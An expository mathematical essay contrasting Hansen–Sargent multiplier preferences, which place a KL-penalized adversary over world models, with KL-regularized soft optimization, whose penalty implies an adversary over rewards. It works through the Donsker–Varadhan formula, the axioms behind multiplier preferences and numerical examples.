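# Ambiguity over rewards and ambiguity over world models in soft optimization

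## The decision problem and the two places where uncertainty enters

In soft optimization, an agent looks for good actions while limiting how far its behaviour departs from a reference policy, a probability distribution over actions that serves as a default. A designer might want this limit because the reward, the number that scores what the agent does, is often an imperfect measure of what the designer values, so the highest-scoring action may be the one with the most inflated score. A standard way to impose the limit is a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another.

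Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought ideas from robust control engineering into economics, use the same divergence differently, to describe a decision maker who has a probability model of the world and fears that it is wrong. Under multiplier preferences, this person acts as if an opponent could swap the model for a worse one, but with a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the two. A second theorem turns the soft optimizer's penalty into a game against an opponent as well. Whether this makes soft optimization a form of Hansen–Sargent robustness depends on what each opponent can change, and to see that we need a decision problem that keeps beliefs and rewards separate.

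### One action, one outcome

An agent picks an action a from a finite set, and the world returns an outcome s from another finite set. The agent's world model q(s|a) is the probability it gives to outcome s if it takes action a. The reward u(a,s) scores the pair. Averaging the reward over outcomes gives each action a mean reward,

r(a) = Σ_s q(s|a) u(a,s).

A policy π gives each action a probability π(a), and its expected reward is Σ_a π(a) r(a). The reference policy is one such policy, π0.

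Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, use the same one-step problem and explain that it is less restrictive than it looks, because an agent facing a long series of choices can instead choose a complete plan for every contingency at the start. Game theorists do the same when they rewrite a game played in turns as a table of strategies. However, this rewriting hides the order of events and makes the single choice very complicated.

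Expected reward is linear in the probabilities π(a), so there is always an optimal policy that puts all the probability on one action. An agent that only maximizes expected reward therefore never needs to randomize. If an agent strictly prefers to randomize, its objective includes something besides r.

Most of what follows uses a small example with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 for certain. The risky action gives 4 or 0 with equal probability, so its mean reward is 2. The reference policy is uniform, so it takes each action half the time. A plain maximizer always takes the risky action.

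### Not knowing the odds, and not knowing the score

The fair coin behind the risky action is a case of risk, because the agent knows the odds but not the outcome. Ambiguity is uncertainty that the agent does not sum up in a single probability distribution. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), borrow an older contrast between a roulette wheel, which has known probabilities, and a horse race, which does not. They then divide the horse-race side in two. They keep the word "ambiguity" for cases where a decision maker trusts a list of models but does not know how much weight to give each. They use "misspecification" for cases where the decision maker has a model but suspects that the truth lies somewhere near it, in a form nobody has written down. Both count as ambiguity in the wider sense above, and misspecification is the one that multiplier preferences address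 in their account.

Ambiguity can change an agent's choice even when it leaves the agent's best guesses unchanged. Suppose one bet pays 4 if some event happens and 0 if it does not, a second bet pays the reverse, and the agent has no idea how likely the event is. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets gives a one-half chance of 4 however likely the event is. Hansen and Sargent use a similar example to explain uncertainty aversion, an axiom of the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler that allows an agent to prefer the coin toss to either bet. An agent with a single probability for the event could never prefer the toss to both bets, because it would value the toss at the average of their two values.

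In the one-step problem, an agent can be uncertain about two things, q and u. Which of these it is uncertain about is a separate question from how firmly it holds its probabilities.

Suppose the coin in the running example is biased, so that the risky action yields 4 only one time in five. Its true mean is then 0.8. Now suppose instead that the coin is fair but the outcome scored at 4 is really worth 1.5. The true mean is then 0.75. In both cases the agent should have chosen the safe action. The two mistakes have almost the same effect on r(risky), so someone who saw only that number could not tell them apart. Watching the coin land a few hundred times would expose the bias but not the wrong score, since every outcome would still occur as often as the agent predicted. Only the second kind of mistake can affect the safe action. It has one outcome, so redistributing probability among its outcomes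 cannot change its mean, but its score of 1 can still be wrong.

Uncertainty about the reward function u can also be either risk or ambiguity. An agent with a single distribution over possible reward functions would average them and maximize the average, which is itself a reward function. The agent needs a different kind of decision rule only when it cannot, or will not, do that averaging.

### KL divergence and the soft optimizer's objective

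For two distributions p and q on a finite set, the KL divergence is

KL(p||q) = Σ_x p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ),

with natural logarithms here. If q is (1/2, 1/2) and p is (3/4, 1/4), then KL(p||q) = 0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5, about 0.131. Exchanging p and q gives about 0.144, so the order of the arguments matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if p gives some probability to a point that q rules out.

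It is also never negative, and it is zero only when p = q. This follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, which is strict except at t = 1. Summing over the points where p is positive,

−KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) log( q(x)/p(x) ) ≤ Σ p(x) ( q(x)/p(x) − 1 ) ≤ 0.

The definition leaves open what x is. In Hansen and Sargent's use, x is an outcome and q, the second argument of the divergence, is a reference world model that the agent starts from but distrusts. For a soft optimizer, x is an action and q is the reference policy. These two distributions are over different sets, which is easy to forget because both are written as q.

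The soft optimizer with a KL penalty chooses π to maximize

Σ_a π(a) r(a) − (1/β) KL(π||π0).

The agent stays near π0 when β is small and positive, and approaches plain maximization as β grows. With β = 1 in the running example, always taking the risky action gives a reward of 2 minus a penalty of log 2, about 0.69, for a total of 1.31. The uniform policy gives a reward of 1.5 with no penalty. Full maximization therefore does worse than no optimization, and the best policy lies between the two. Other soft optimizers limit the departure from π0 differently. For instance, a quantilizer samples from the best fraction of actions as measured by π0. But the KL version is the one with the well-known link to robustness.

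Ortega and Lee call this objective the free energy, after its counterpart in physics. They use the penalty to represent the effort of moving from a prior policy to a better one when an agent lacks the resources to evaluate every option, rather than to represent either of the two doubts. They also list other derivations of the formula, including ones from statistical mechanics, from axioms that treat utility and information as commensurable, and from limits on how much information a robot loses when it updates its policy. The list also includes the robust-control methods that Hansen and Sargent adopted for model misspecification. With so many derivations, we cannot tell from the objective alone which reading is right.

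### How a penalty becomes an opponent

The tool for this is the convex conjugate. For a function F of a number x, the conjugate is

F*(y) = max over x of { xy − F(x) },

or the least upper bound, where no x attains the maximum. If F(x) = x²/2, the best x is y, and F*(y) = y²/2. For a convex function, under a mild continuity condition, taking the conjugate twice returns the original function. In this example that means x²/2 = max over y of { xy − y²/2 }. Changing the sign of both sides turns the maximum into a minimum:

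−x²/2 = min over y of { −xy + y²/2 }.

An agent that receives a penalty of x²/2 for choosing x gets the same total if the penalty is replaced by an opponent who tries to minimize that total. The opponent chooses a number y, subtracts y from the agent's total for each unit of x, and adds back y²/2. The opponent's best choice is y = x, so the amount subtracted per unit increases with x, and the agent's net loss is x² − x²/2 = x²/2.

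### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

For KL divergence the conjugate is the logarithm of an exponential average. Let q be a distribution that gives positive probability to every point of a finite set, and write E_q for an average under q. Then, for every real-valued function f on the set,

(1) log E_q[exp f] = max over p of { E_p[f] − KL(p||q) },

and, for every distribution p,

(2) KL(p||q) = max over f of { E_p[f] − log E_q[exp f] }.

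Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, credits the finite case to Solomon Kullback and the general case to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, after whom the result is named. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) cites an exercise in Kullback's 1959 book for the finite case and says that Arnold Zellner rediscovered the result in statistics in 1988.

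The proof takes a few lines. Tilt q towards the points where f is large, by defining

q_f(x) = q(x) exp f(x) / E_q[exp f].

This is a probability distribution, because the denominator makes it sum to one. Now expand the divergence of any p from it. Since log q_f(x) = log q(x) + f(x) − log E_q[exp f],

KL(p||q_f) = KL(p||q) − E_p[f] + log E_q[exp f].

The left side is never negative, so E_p[f] − KL(p||q) is at most log E_q[exp f], with equality if and only if p = q_f. This proves (1) and shows that q_f is the unique maximizer.

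For (2), holding p fixed and rearranging the same inequality gives KL(p||q) ≥ E_p[f] − log E_q[exp f] for every f. The two sides are equal when q_f = p, which holds for f = log(p/q). Adding a constant to f doesn't change the bound, because the constant cancels. If p gives zero probability to some point, the best f would have to be minus infinity there, so finite-valued functions can approach the maximum but not reach it.

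We can check (1) and (2) with the earlier numbers. Let q be (1/2, 1/2) and f be (log 3, 0). Then E_q[exp f] = 2, so the left side of (1) is log 2, about 0.693. The tilted distribution is (3/4, 1/4), under which f averages 0.824. Its divergence from q is 0.131, and subtracting this from 0.824 gives 0.693, which matches the left side. For (2), fix p at (3/4, 1/4). The same f gives 0.824 − 0.693 = 0.131, which equals the divergence. The function f = (1, 0) gives about 0.130, slightly less than the divergence.

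The same inequality therefore gives two optimization problems. Problem (1) fixes the function and optimizes over distributions, while (2) fixes the distribution and optimizes over functions. Changing the sign of the objective turns either one into an adversary's problem.

Put f = −g in (1) and reverse the sign. The result, which *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) states as a corollary, is

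−log E_q[exp(−g)] = min over p of { E_p[g] + KL(p||q) }.

Here an opponent picks a distribution that makes the average of g low, and pays for moving away from q. If x is an outcome and g is the reward, this is a belief adversary, the one behind multiplier preferences. Reversing the sign in (2) gives

−KL(p||q) = min over f of { log E_q[exp f] − E_p[f] }.

Now the opponent leaves p as the agent chose it and picks a function whose average under p is subtracted from the agent's expected payoff. If x is an action and p is the agent's policy, the function is a perturbation Δr of the reward. This opponent is called a reward adversary, and it is implicit in the soft optimizer's penalty.

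The two are easy to confuse because formula (1) also describes the soft optimizer's own choice. The agent also searches over distributions under a KL penalty, but it wants a high average where the adversary wants a low one. Ortega and Lee point out that as β goes from plus infinity through zero to minus infinity, the optimal value of their objective goes from the maximum reward, through the average under the prior, to the minimum. With a negative β, the expression that scored a soft optimizer has the form of the belief adversary's problem. Although the formulas differ only by a minus sign, one describes an agent choosing its own actions and the other describes an opponent choosing how the world responds.

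We can apply both games to the running example. Let θ be the belief adversary's penalty per unit of KL divergence, and set θ = 1 and β = 1, with π0 uniform as before. In one game, the adversary may change the bias of the coin behind the risky action. In the other, the coin is fair, and the adversary may change the mean rewards of 1 and 2. Both games contain a KL term with the same weight. Does a KL penalty express doubt about what will happen or about how good it is?

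## Multiplier preferences: an adversary that distorts beliefs

In the game over the coin, the agent is unsure what will happen. Multiplier preferences rank each action by its value after the belief adversary has replaced the fair-coin model q with a worse distribution p, subject to a penalty on the adversary of θ per unit of KL divergence. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, Strzalecki (2011) worked out which patterns of choice this criterion implies. He interprets it as the attitude of someone who has a best guess and finds other distributions plausible, but less so the further they are from that guess.

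### The value of an action and its worst-case belief

Fix an action and write q(s) and u(s) for the probability and reward of each outcome under it. The action's value is

V = min over p of { Σ_s p(s) u(s) + θ KL(p||q) }.

Dividing by θ turns this into the minimization that the Donsker–Varadhan formula solves, with u/θ as the function. The worst-case belief is therefore q tilted towards the outcomes with low rewards,

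p*(s) = q(s) exp(−u(s)/θ) / Z, where Z = E_q[exp(−u/θ)],

and multiplying the minimum by θ again gives

V = −θ log E_q[exp(−u/θ)].

Rearranging the formula for p* shows that u(s) + θ log(p*(s)/q(s)) equals V for every outcome s, so the opponent gains nothing by moving a little probability from one outcome to another.

Suppose θ = 1 in the running example. The safe action has only one outcome, so the opponent has nothing to distort and the action is worth 1. For the risky action, Z is (exp(−4) + 1)/2, or about 0.509, so the action is worth about 0.675, and an agent choosing between the two takes the safe one. The worst-case belief gives the reward of 4 a probability of about 0.018. Under this belief, the reward plus the log probability ratio is the same for both outcomes, as it should be, since 4 + log(0.018/0.5) and 0 + log(0.982/0.5) are each about 0.675. The value of 0.675 is not a forecast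 of the reward, because the average reward under this belief is only 0.072 and the other 0.603 is the opponent's penalty for distorting the belief.

The two actions tie at θ = 1.64, and the agent takes the risky one when θ is larger. The risky action's value rises toward its mean of 2 as θ grows without limit, and falls toward 0, the worst outcome that q allows, as θ shrinks to zero. For large θ, the value is close to E_q[u] − Var_q[u]/(2θ). At θ = 10, this approximation gives 1.8 and the exact value is 1.801.

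The criterion also gives the agent a guarantee. Since V is a minimum, every distribution p satisfies

E_p[u] ≥ V − θ KL(p||q).

If the truth is p, the expected reward is at least V minus a penalty that grows with the modelling error. An agent that picks the action with the highest V maximizes this bound at zero error, and θ sets how fast the bound falls as the error grows. The adversary is a device for computing the bound, so the agent need not believe that one exists.

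### Penalties and fixed sets of beliefs

Instead of charging the opponent for each unit of divergence, we could give it a free budget and forbid it to go further. The action's value is then

K(η) = min { E_p[u] : KL(p||q) ≤ η }.

Economists call these constraint preferences. In the running example, lowering the probability of the payoff of 4 to 1/4 reduces the risky action's mean to 1. That distribution has a divergence of 0.131 from the fair coin, so a constraint agent takes the risky action if η is below 0.131 and the safe one if η is above it.

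For any one action the two forms carry the same information. An opponent who pays by the unit can first decide how far to go and then choose the worst belief within that distance, so

V(θ) = min over η ≥ 0 of { K(η) + θη }.

The reverse formula is K(η) = max over θ ≥ 0 of { V(θ) − ηθ }. Here θ is the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint, the rate at which K(η) falls as η increases, hence the name "multiplier preferences". *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) derives the same pair of formulas for full control problems, in which the decision maker optimizes too.

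But an agent with a fixed θ can choose differently from an agent with a fixed η. At η = 0.131, the matching θ for the risky action is 4/log 3, about 3.64. A multiplier agent with that θ values the risky action at 1.48 and takes it, while the constraint agent is indifferent. For the safe action, the matching θ is zero because the adversary can't use its budget to lower the action's value. The θ that matches a given η therefore changes from one action to the next, and no single pair of θ and η makes the two agents rank all actions the same way.

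Constraint preferences are a special case of maxmin expected utility, in which an agent values each option at its lowest expected utility over a closed, convex set of probability distributions. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms under which an agent follows this rule. The agent's preferences determine the set, which need not be centred on a reference model. A KL ball around q is one such set, and as Hansen and colleagues point out, using it saves the modeller from specifying every distribution in the set.

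Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, found a class that contains all of these. A variational agent values an option at

min over p of { E_p[u] + c(p) },

where c is a convex cost function whose lowest value is zero. The function u carries the agent's attitude to risk and c its attitude to ambiguity. Lowering c reduces the value of uncertain actions and leaves sure rewards alone, so a lower cost function means a more cautious agent. If c is θ KL(p||q), we get multiplier preferences, and if c is zero on a set and infinite outside it, we get maxmin.

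The two can also be combined. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) studies statisticians who distrust their model but trust some of its implications, such as the average of some quantity. Its "constrained multiplier" criterion limits the opponent to distributions that respect those implications and penalizes KL divergence within that set. The table applies each rule to the risky action, where p is the probability of the payoff of 4. The safe action is always worth 1.

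| Agent | Cost of a belief p | Value of the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the fair coin | 0 at p = 0.5, otherwise infinite | 2 |
| Multiplier, θ = 1 | KL divergence from the fair coin | 0.675 |
| Constraint, η = 0.05 | 0 if the divergence is at most 0.05, otherwise infinite | 1.37 |
| Maxmin over p from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 in that range, otherwise infinite | 0.8 |
| Constrained multiplier, θ = 1, p at least 0.3 | KL divergence if p ≥ 0.3, otherwise infinite | 1.28 |

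The constrained multiplier agent has the same θ as the plain one, but it takes the risky action because it assumes the payoff of 4 occurs at least 30% of the time.

### Which axioms pick out the KL penalty

All these agents could behave sensibly in a given problem, so we need to know what using KL divergence commits an agent to. Strzalecki answers this in a setting that combines the horse race and the roulette wheel. Nature picks a state whose probability is not given, and an act specifies a lottery with known odds for each state. The state's probability cannot depend on the act, so we let a state specify how the coin would land if the agent took the risky action.

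Variational agents satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity and continuity. They like one act at least as much as another if the first act's lottery is at least as good in every state. They are also uncertainty averse in the sense of the earlier coin-toss example. The subclasses differ in how much of expected utility's independence axiom they keep.

Suppose a trusted fair coin decides whether the agent keeps its reward or gets 0, whichever action it takes. This halves the value of each reward, so the safe action gives 0.5 and the risky one gives 2 or 0. The multiplier agent with θ = 1 now values the risky action at 0.566 and switches to it, because the stakes have halved while the opponent's penalty for distorting beliefs has stayed the same. This violates certainty independence, the axiom that mixing two acts with the same sure prize never changes their order. Maxmin and constraint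 agents satisfy the axiom, since halving all rewards also halves the values they assign. Multiplier agents satisfy a weaker version, in which changing the sure prize while keeping its probability fixed never changes the order.

Multiplier agents instead keep Savage's sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same results outside some event, then changing those shared results cannot reverse the ranking. This holds because ranking acts by V is the same as ranking them by −Σ q(s) exp(−u(s)/θ), and terms that two acts share cancel. Maxmin agents can violate the principle. In one of Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiments, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. For a maxmin agent that considers every proportion, the worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on black, so it bets on red. If yellow also wins in both bets, the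 worst cases become 1/3 and 2/3, and it switches to black. A multiplier agent cannot make this switch if all three colours are outcomes of the model it distrusts.

Strzalecki proved that when at least three separate events matter to a variational agent, the agent has multiplier preferences if and only if it also satisfies the sure-thing principle and a technical continuity condition. None of the axioms involves KL divergence. In outline, the sure-thing principle makes the criterion a sum Σ q(s) φ(u(s)) for some increasing function φ. The weak form of certainty independence requires that adding a constant k to every utility leave the ranking unchanged, so for each k there are constants a > 0 and b such that φ(x + k) = aφ(x) + b for all x. Only linear and exponential functions have this property. Uncertainty aversion rules out the convex exponentials, so φ is either linear, which gives expected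 utility, or φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ), which the Donsker–Varadhan formula turns into a KL penalty.

The theorem also implies that the agent's choices determine q exactly and θ relative to the scale of u, so if every utility is doubled, θ must double too. Whether θ = 1 represents a strong or a weak fear of error therefore depends on the units of the reward.

### Distrust or risk aversion

The formula that made the axioms work also makes the agent's choices hard to interpret. Among acts that give a fixed prize in each state, with no lotteries of known odds, the agent maximizes the expectation under q of −exp(−u/θ). An agent that fully trusts q but has this more concave utility function makes exactly the same choices. In the running example with θ = 1, this second agent scores the risky action at −0.509 and the safe one at −exp(−1), about −0.368, so it also takes the safe one.

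Control theorists knew about this kind of agent before economists had multiplier preferences. In risk-sensitive control, a controller trusts its model and minimizes the expected exponential of its costs, which penalizes variability. Strzalecki credits Jacobson in 1973 and Whittle in 1981, among others, with versions of the observation that this criterion and multiplier preferences rank such acts identically. An agent whose choices fit multiplier preferences may therefore be completely confident in the odds and dislike variability. If every probability in a task is the agent's own estimate, no amount of choice data from that task can distinguish this dislike from doubt about the model.

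To separate them, we need to compare odds the agent has estimated with odds it trusts, as another of Ellsberg's experiments does. One urn contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix, and a second contains 50 of each. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they prefer to bet on the second urn. A concave utility function cannot explain this preference, because it would apply equally to both urns. A multiplier agent with θ = 1 and a prize worth 4 values a bet on the second urn at 2, because the opponent cannot change that urn's odds, and a bet on the first at 0.675.

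Strzalecki uses this to measure θ. We ask a person what sure amount of money they find as good as a bet on the known urn, and the answer determines the curvature of u. Then we ask the same question about the unknown urn, and the gap between the two answers determines θ. For example, if the person's utility is linear in money and the prize is 4, the first answer is 2. If the second answer is 1, then θ is 1.64.

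Strzalecki also proves a version without a physical lottery, in which there are two subjective sources of uncertainty and the opponent can distort the agent's beliefs about only one of them. But the agent cannot trust one event inside the distrusted model while doubting the rest. *Probabilistic Sophistication and Variational Preferences* shows that if a variational agent ranks acts only by the probabilities of their consequences, and the independence axiom holds for bets on even one event, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. A single KL penalty applies distrust to every uncertain event in the penalty's domain, so a modeller who wants the agent to trust one coin and doubt another has to keep the trusted coin outside it.

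### The adversary in sequential problems

When an agent acts many times, the opponent can distort each transition. Let P(s'|s,a) be the reference probability of moving from state s to state s' after action a, let r(s,a) be the immediate reward, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of a state then satisfies

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ min over p of [ Σ_s' p(s') V(s') + θ KL(p||P(·|s,a)) ] }.

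Applying the one-step result to the inner minimum gives

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) − γθ log Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) exp(−V(s')/θ) },

and the worst-case transition probabilities are proportional to P(s'|s,a) exp(−V(s')/θ). This is a case of the general form that Strzalecki (2013) uses for dynamic models of ambiguity: today's utility plus the discounted certainty equivalent of tomorrow's value. The aversion to ambiguity is all in the certainty equivalent.

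The adversary distorts the transition probabilities but cannot change the reward r(s,a). It puts extra probability on next states with a low continuation value V(s'), even if nothing bad has happened there yet. The size of the distortion therefore depends on what the agent can do later. Suppose the risky action gives no immediate reward and leads with equal reference probability to a state worth 4 or a state worth 0. Ignoring discounting and with θ = 1, the worst-case probability of the good state is 0.018, as before. If the agent later gains a way to recover, so that the bad state is worth 3, this probability rises to 0.27. The action's robust value is then 3.38, close to its mean of 3.5, because the ability to recover makes the agent less exposed to errors in the transition model.

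Hansen and colleagues work in continuous time, where the result is even simpler. The state x drifts at rate μ and receives random shocks of size σ. The opponent may add a vector h to the mean of the shocks, which shifts the drift to μ + σh and incurs a penalty of θ|h|²/2 per unit of time. If V_x is the gradient of the value function and σ' is the transpose of σ, the opponent's best distortion is h = −σ'V_x/θ. The agent's net loss is |σ'V_x|²/(2θ), which is the local variance of its continuation value divided by 2θ. The Bellman equation is identical to that of risk-sensitive control, so the identification problem also arises in the dynamic setting.

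The opponent can change the drift but not the size of the shocks, because changing the shock size would make the KL penalty infinite. In continuous time, a wrong shock size can be detected from even a short record, while a wrong drift can stay hidden for a long time. Hansen and colleagues also allow distortions that only an infinitely long record would reveal. If they ruled these out, the agent's beliefs would eventually converge to the truth and it would stop fearing misspecification.

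In a sequential problem, the constraint form needs an extra state variable, which Hansen and colleagues call continuation entropy. It tracks the opponent's remaining budget, which the opponent allocates across possible futures. Along the solution, the current state and θ together determine this variable, so the penalty form can leave it out. This makes the penalty form easier to solve, and Strzalecki cites tractability as the reason applied work uses multiplier preferences and rarely constraint preferences.

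### The worst-case model as a belief

We can also describe a robust agent without referring to an opponent. If we can find a fixed model under which the robust decision is the best one, an ordinary Bayesian who believed that model would make the same decision, and we could ask whether the belief is reasonable.

Such a model exists if the agent does equally well whether it moves before or after the opponent. This condition can fail when there are only two actions. At θ = 2, for example, the multiplier agent values the risky action at 1.13 and takes it. But under the worst-case belief for that action, the risky action's mean reward is only 0.48, and an agent that held this belief would take the safe action instead.

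The gap disappears if the agent can divide its stake between the two actions. With θ = 1 again, an agent that puts a share m on the risky action receives 1 + 3m if the coin lands well and 1 − m if it does not. The best share is (log 3)/4, about 0.27, and the worst-case belief against it gives the good outcome a probability of 1/4. Both actions have a mean of 1 under that belief, so the division is a best response to it. The agent's value rises from 1 to 1.13.

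Randomizing with a trusted coin works the same way if the opponent has to fix the odds before seeing which action the agent drew. If the opponent can react to the draw, randomizing only averages 1 and 0.675, so the agent should take the safe action.

Hansen and colleagues state a condition under which the order of play does not matter in their dynamic games, and they construct the corresponding belief. The opponent's distortion depends on the state, which the agent's actions influence, but a Bayesian does not think it can improve the laws of nature by steering the state. Hansen and colleagues therefore make the distortion depend on a copy of the state that the agent cannot affect and that matches the real state when the agent behaves optimally.

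We can check this belief against data. Hansen and colleagues cite Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), who judge θ by how hard it would be to distinguish the worst-case model from the reference model with the data available. Suppose a statistician sees some tosses of the coin, knows that it follows one of two models, and picks the one that makes the tosses more likely. If the models put the probability of the payoff of 4 at 1/2 and 1/4, the average chance of picking the wrong one is about 20% after ten tosses and 3% after fifty. If they put it at 1/2 and 0.018, the chance is about 1% after ten. An agent that has watched this coin land many times would have trouble justifying θ = 1 when it evaluates the risky action, because its own experience has ruled out the belief behind its value of 0.675, though an agent with no record of the coin would have no such evidence.

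### Several models, all possibly wrong

So far the agent has had one reference model. In practice it may have several, each with some scientific motivation, and doubt both which of them is right and whether any of them is. Hansen and Sargent's distinction between ambiguity and misspecification separates these two doubts, and Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, build a criterion that includes both. They call the motivated models structured. Unstructured models have no motivation of their own, and they serve only to represent ways in which the structured ones could fail. For a set Q of structured models the criterion is

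min over q in Q of min over p of { E_p[u] + θ KL(p||q) }.

The inner minimum is the multiplier criterion for one model, and the outer minimum is maxmin over the set. Suppose an agent has two models of the coin, which give the payoff of 4 a probability of 0.5 and 0.4. If the agent is sure that one of them is correct, θ is infinite and the risky action is worth 1.6, the lower of the two means. If the agent fears that both are wrong and has θ = 1, the risky action is worth about 0.50. The first agent faces misspecification but doesn't care about it, so it takes the risky action. The second agent takes the safe one.

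Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from two rankings. The first places one act above another only if its multiplier value is higher under every structured model, which leaves many pairs unranked. The second orders those pairs cautiously, by comparing each act's lowest multiplier value over the set of structured models.

An agent may also have some idea of how likely each structured model is, and distrust that too. It then needs a price ξ for changing the weights on the models, besides the price θ for departing from any one of them. If v_π is the multiplier value of an action under model π, and μ gives the weights, the action is worth

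−ξ log E_μ[exp(−v_π/ξ)].

Hansen and Sargent (2007) used a similar pair of penalties for a decision maker who has to infer a hidden state, and noted that they could replace the two operations with one when the penalty parameters were equal. In *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, Hashidate (2026) proves that if the agent gives positive weight to more than one model, the two penalties amount to a single KL penalty on the joint distribution of model and outcome if and only if ξ = θ. The KL divergence of a joint distribution is the divergence of the model weights plus the average divergence within each model, so a single penalty has to apply the same coefficient to both.

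When ξ = θ, the value of an action also depends only on the weighted average of the models' probabilities. Since exp(−v_π/θ) equals E_π[exp(−u/θ)], averaging it over models gives the same result as averaging the models' probabilities and then applying the one-model formula. Take two equally weighted models that put the chance of the payoff of 4 at 0.3 and 0.7, with θ = 1. Their multiplier values for the risky action are 0.349 and 1.162. If ξ is also 1, the action is worth 0.675, the same as under a single model that puts the chance at 0.5. If the agent trusts its weights completely, the action is worth the plain average of the two values, 0.755. As ξ falls towards zero, the action's worth approaches the lower value, 0.349.

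When the prices differ, the agent's caution varies with the action. For small stakes, Hashidate shows that it behaves as if it had a single price θ', with

1/θ' = (1 − R)/θ + R/ξ,

where R is the share of the payoff's variance that comes from the models disagreeing about its mean. His example is an investor with two forecasts that agree on the chance of a normal year but disagree on the split between boom and crash. If θ = 1 and ξ = 3, a claim that pays in a normal year requires a θ' of exactly 1, and a claim that pays in a boom requires about 1.06. The difference is small because disagreement accounts for only about a tenth of the boom claim's variance. In principle, though, comparing such claims reveals both prices, provided the observer knows which models the agent has in mind.

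Applied work often replaces several models with their average and puts one KL penalty on the result. This is valid only if the two penalty coefficients are equal. They need not be, since one reflects doubt about the models' forecasts and the other reflects doubt about the agent's judgment in weighing the models. An agent with equal coefficients also cannot respond to how much its models disagree, as the coin models with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 show, and doing so is usually the reason for keeping more than one model.

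## KL-regularized choice: an adversary that distorts rewards

Multiplier preferences contain an opponent from the start. The soft optimizer's objective contains only a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

J(π) = Σ_a π(a) r(a) − (1/β) KL(π||π0).

The reward adversary appears when we rewrite that penalty.

### The policy that the penalty produces

Put f = βr in the Donsker–Varadhan formula (1) and divide by β. The highest value that J can reach is

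V = (1/β) log E_π0[exp(βr)],

and the only policy that reaches it is

π*(a) = π0(a) exp(βr(a)) / E_π0[exp(βr)].

The formula multiplies each action's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's reward. An action that π0 never takes keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

With β = 1 in the running example, the risky action's factor is e times the safe action's, so its probability is e/(1 + e), or about 0.731. This policy has a mean reward of 1.731 and a KL divergence of 0.111 from the uniform policy, so V = 1.620. That is higher than the values found earlier for the uniform policy (1.5) and plain maximization (1.31).

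### From the penalty to the opponent

Formula (2), with f = βΔr, expresses the penalty as a maximum over functions:

(1/β) KL(π||π0) = max over Δr of { E_π[Δr] − (1/β) log E_π0[exp(βΔr)] }.

Since a constant added to every Δr(a) cancels, we can choose the one that makes E_π0[exp(βΔr)] equal to 1, and the second term vanishes. Letting the exponential average fall below 1 gains nothing. The logarithm is then negative, and since the whole expression can't exceed the penalty, E_π[Δr] must be smaller than the penalty. So

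(1/β) KL(π||π0) = max { E_π[Δr] : E_π0[exp(βΔr)] ≤ 1 },

and the soft optimizer's objective becomes

J(π) = min { E_π[r − Δr] : E_π0[exp(βΔr)] ≤ 1 }.

The agent chooses a policy, and then the reward adversary subtracts Δr(a) from the reward of each action. A negative Δr(a) raises the reward. The adversary can use any perturbation that satisfies the constraint, at no cost. Its best choice follows from the proof of formula (2), where the maximizing function was log(p/q):

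Δr(a) = (1/β) log( π(a)/π0(a) ).

This satisfies the constraint exactly, because the average of π/π0 under π0 is 1. The adversary lowers the reward of actions that the agent takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises the reward of actions it takes less often. When the agent takes the risky action with probability 0.731, the adversary subtracts 0.380 from that action's reward and adds 0.620 to the safe action's reward. The agent's average loss is 0.731 × 0.380 − 0.269 × 0.620 = 0.111, which equals the KL penalty.

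In Ortega and Lee's version of this game, the adversary subtracts C(a) from the reward for each action and incurs a penalty of E_π0[exp(βC)] instead of facing a constraint. The optimal C(a) differs from the Δr above only by (log β)/β, which is the same for every action, so it has the same effect on the agent's choice. The constrained form comes from *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) and makes it easier to see which reward errors the KL penalty protects against.

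### Which rewards the adversary can reach

By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. Therefore

exp(β E_π0[Δr]) ≤ E_π0[exp(βΔr)] ≤ 1,

and so E_π0[Δr] ≤ 0. The adversary cannot lower the mean reward of the reference policy. In the running example it raises that mean, from 1.5 to 1.62.

The set of allowed perturbations therefore encodes trust in π0. A soft optimizer acts as if the reward might be wrong in many ways but does not overestimate how good the reference policy is. A designer who has watched the reference policy for a long time may have good reason to make this assumption, but it is hard to justify if π0 is uniform over actions that nobody has tried.

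The constraint also limits the loss on each action separately. The terms of the exponential average are positive and sum to at most 1, so none of them exceeds 1. This means

Δr(a) ≤ (1/β) log( 1/π0(a) ).

With β = 1, the adversary can lower an action's reward by at most 0.693 if the reference policy takes that action half the time, by up to 6.9 if it takes it one time in a thousand, and by any amount if it never takes it. The penalty therefore guards against larger reward cuts where the reference policy seldom goes. The adversary can raise rewards without limit, and it often has to raise some, because any cut to one action requires an increase somewhere else. Brekelmans and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that the constraint forces on the adversary in every state.

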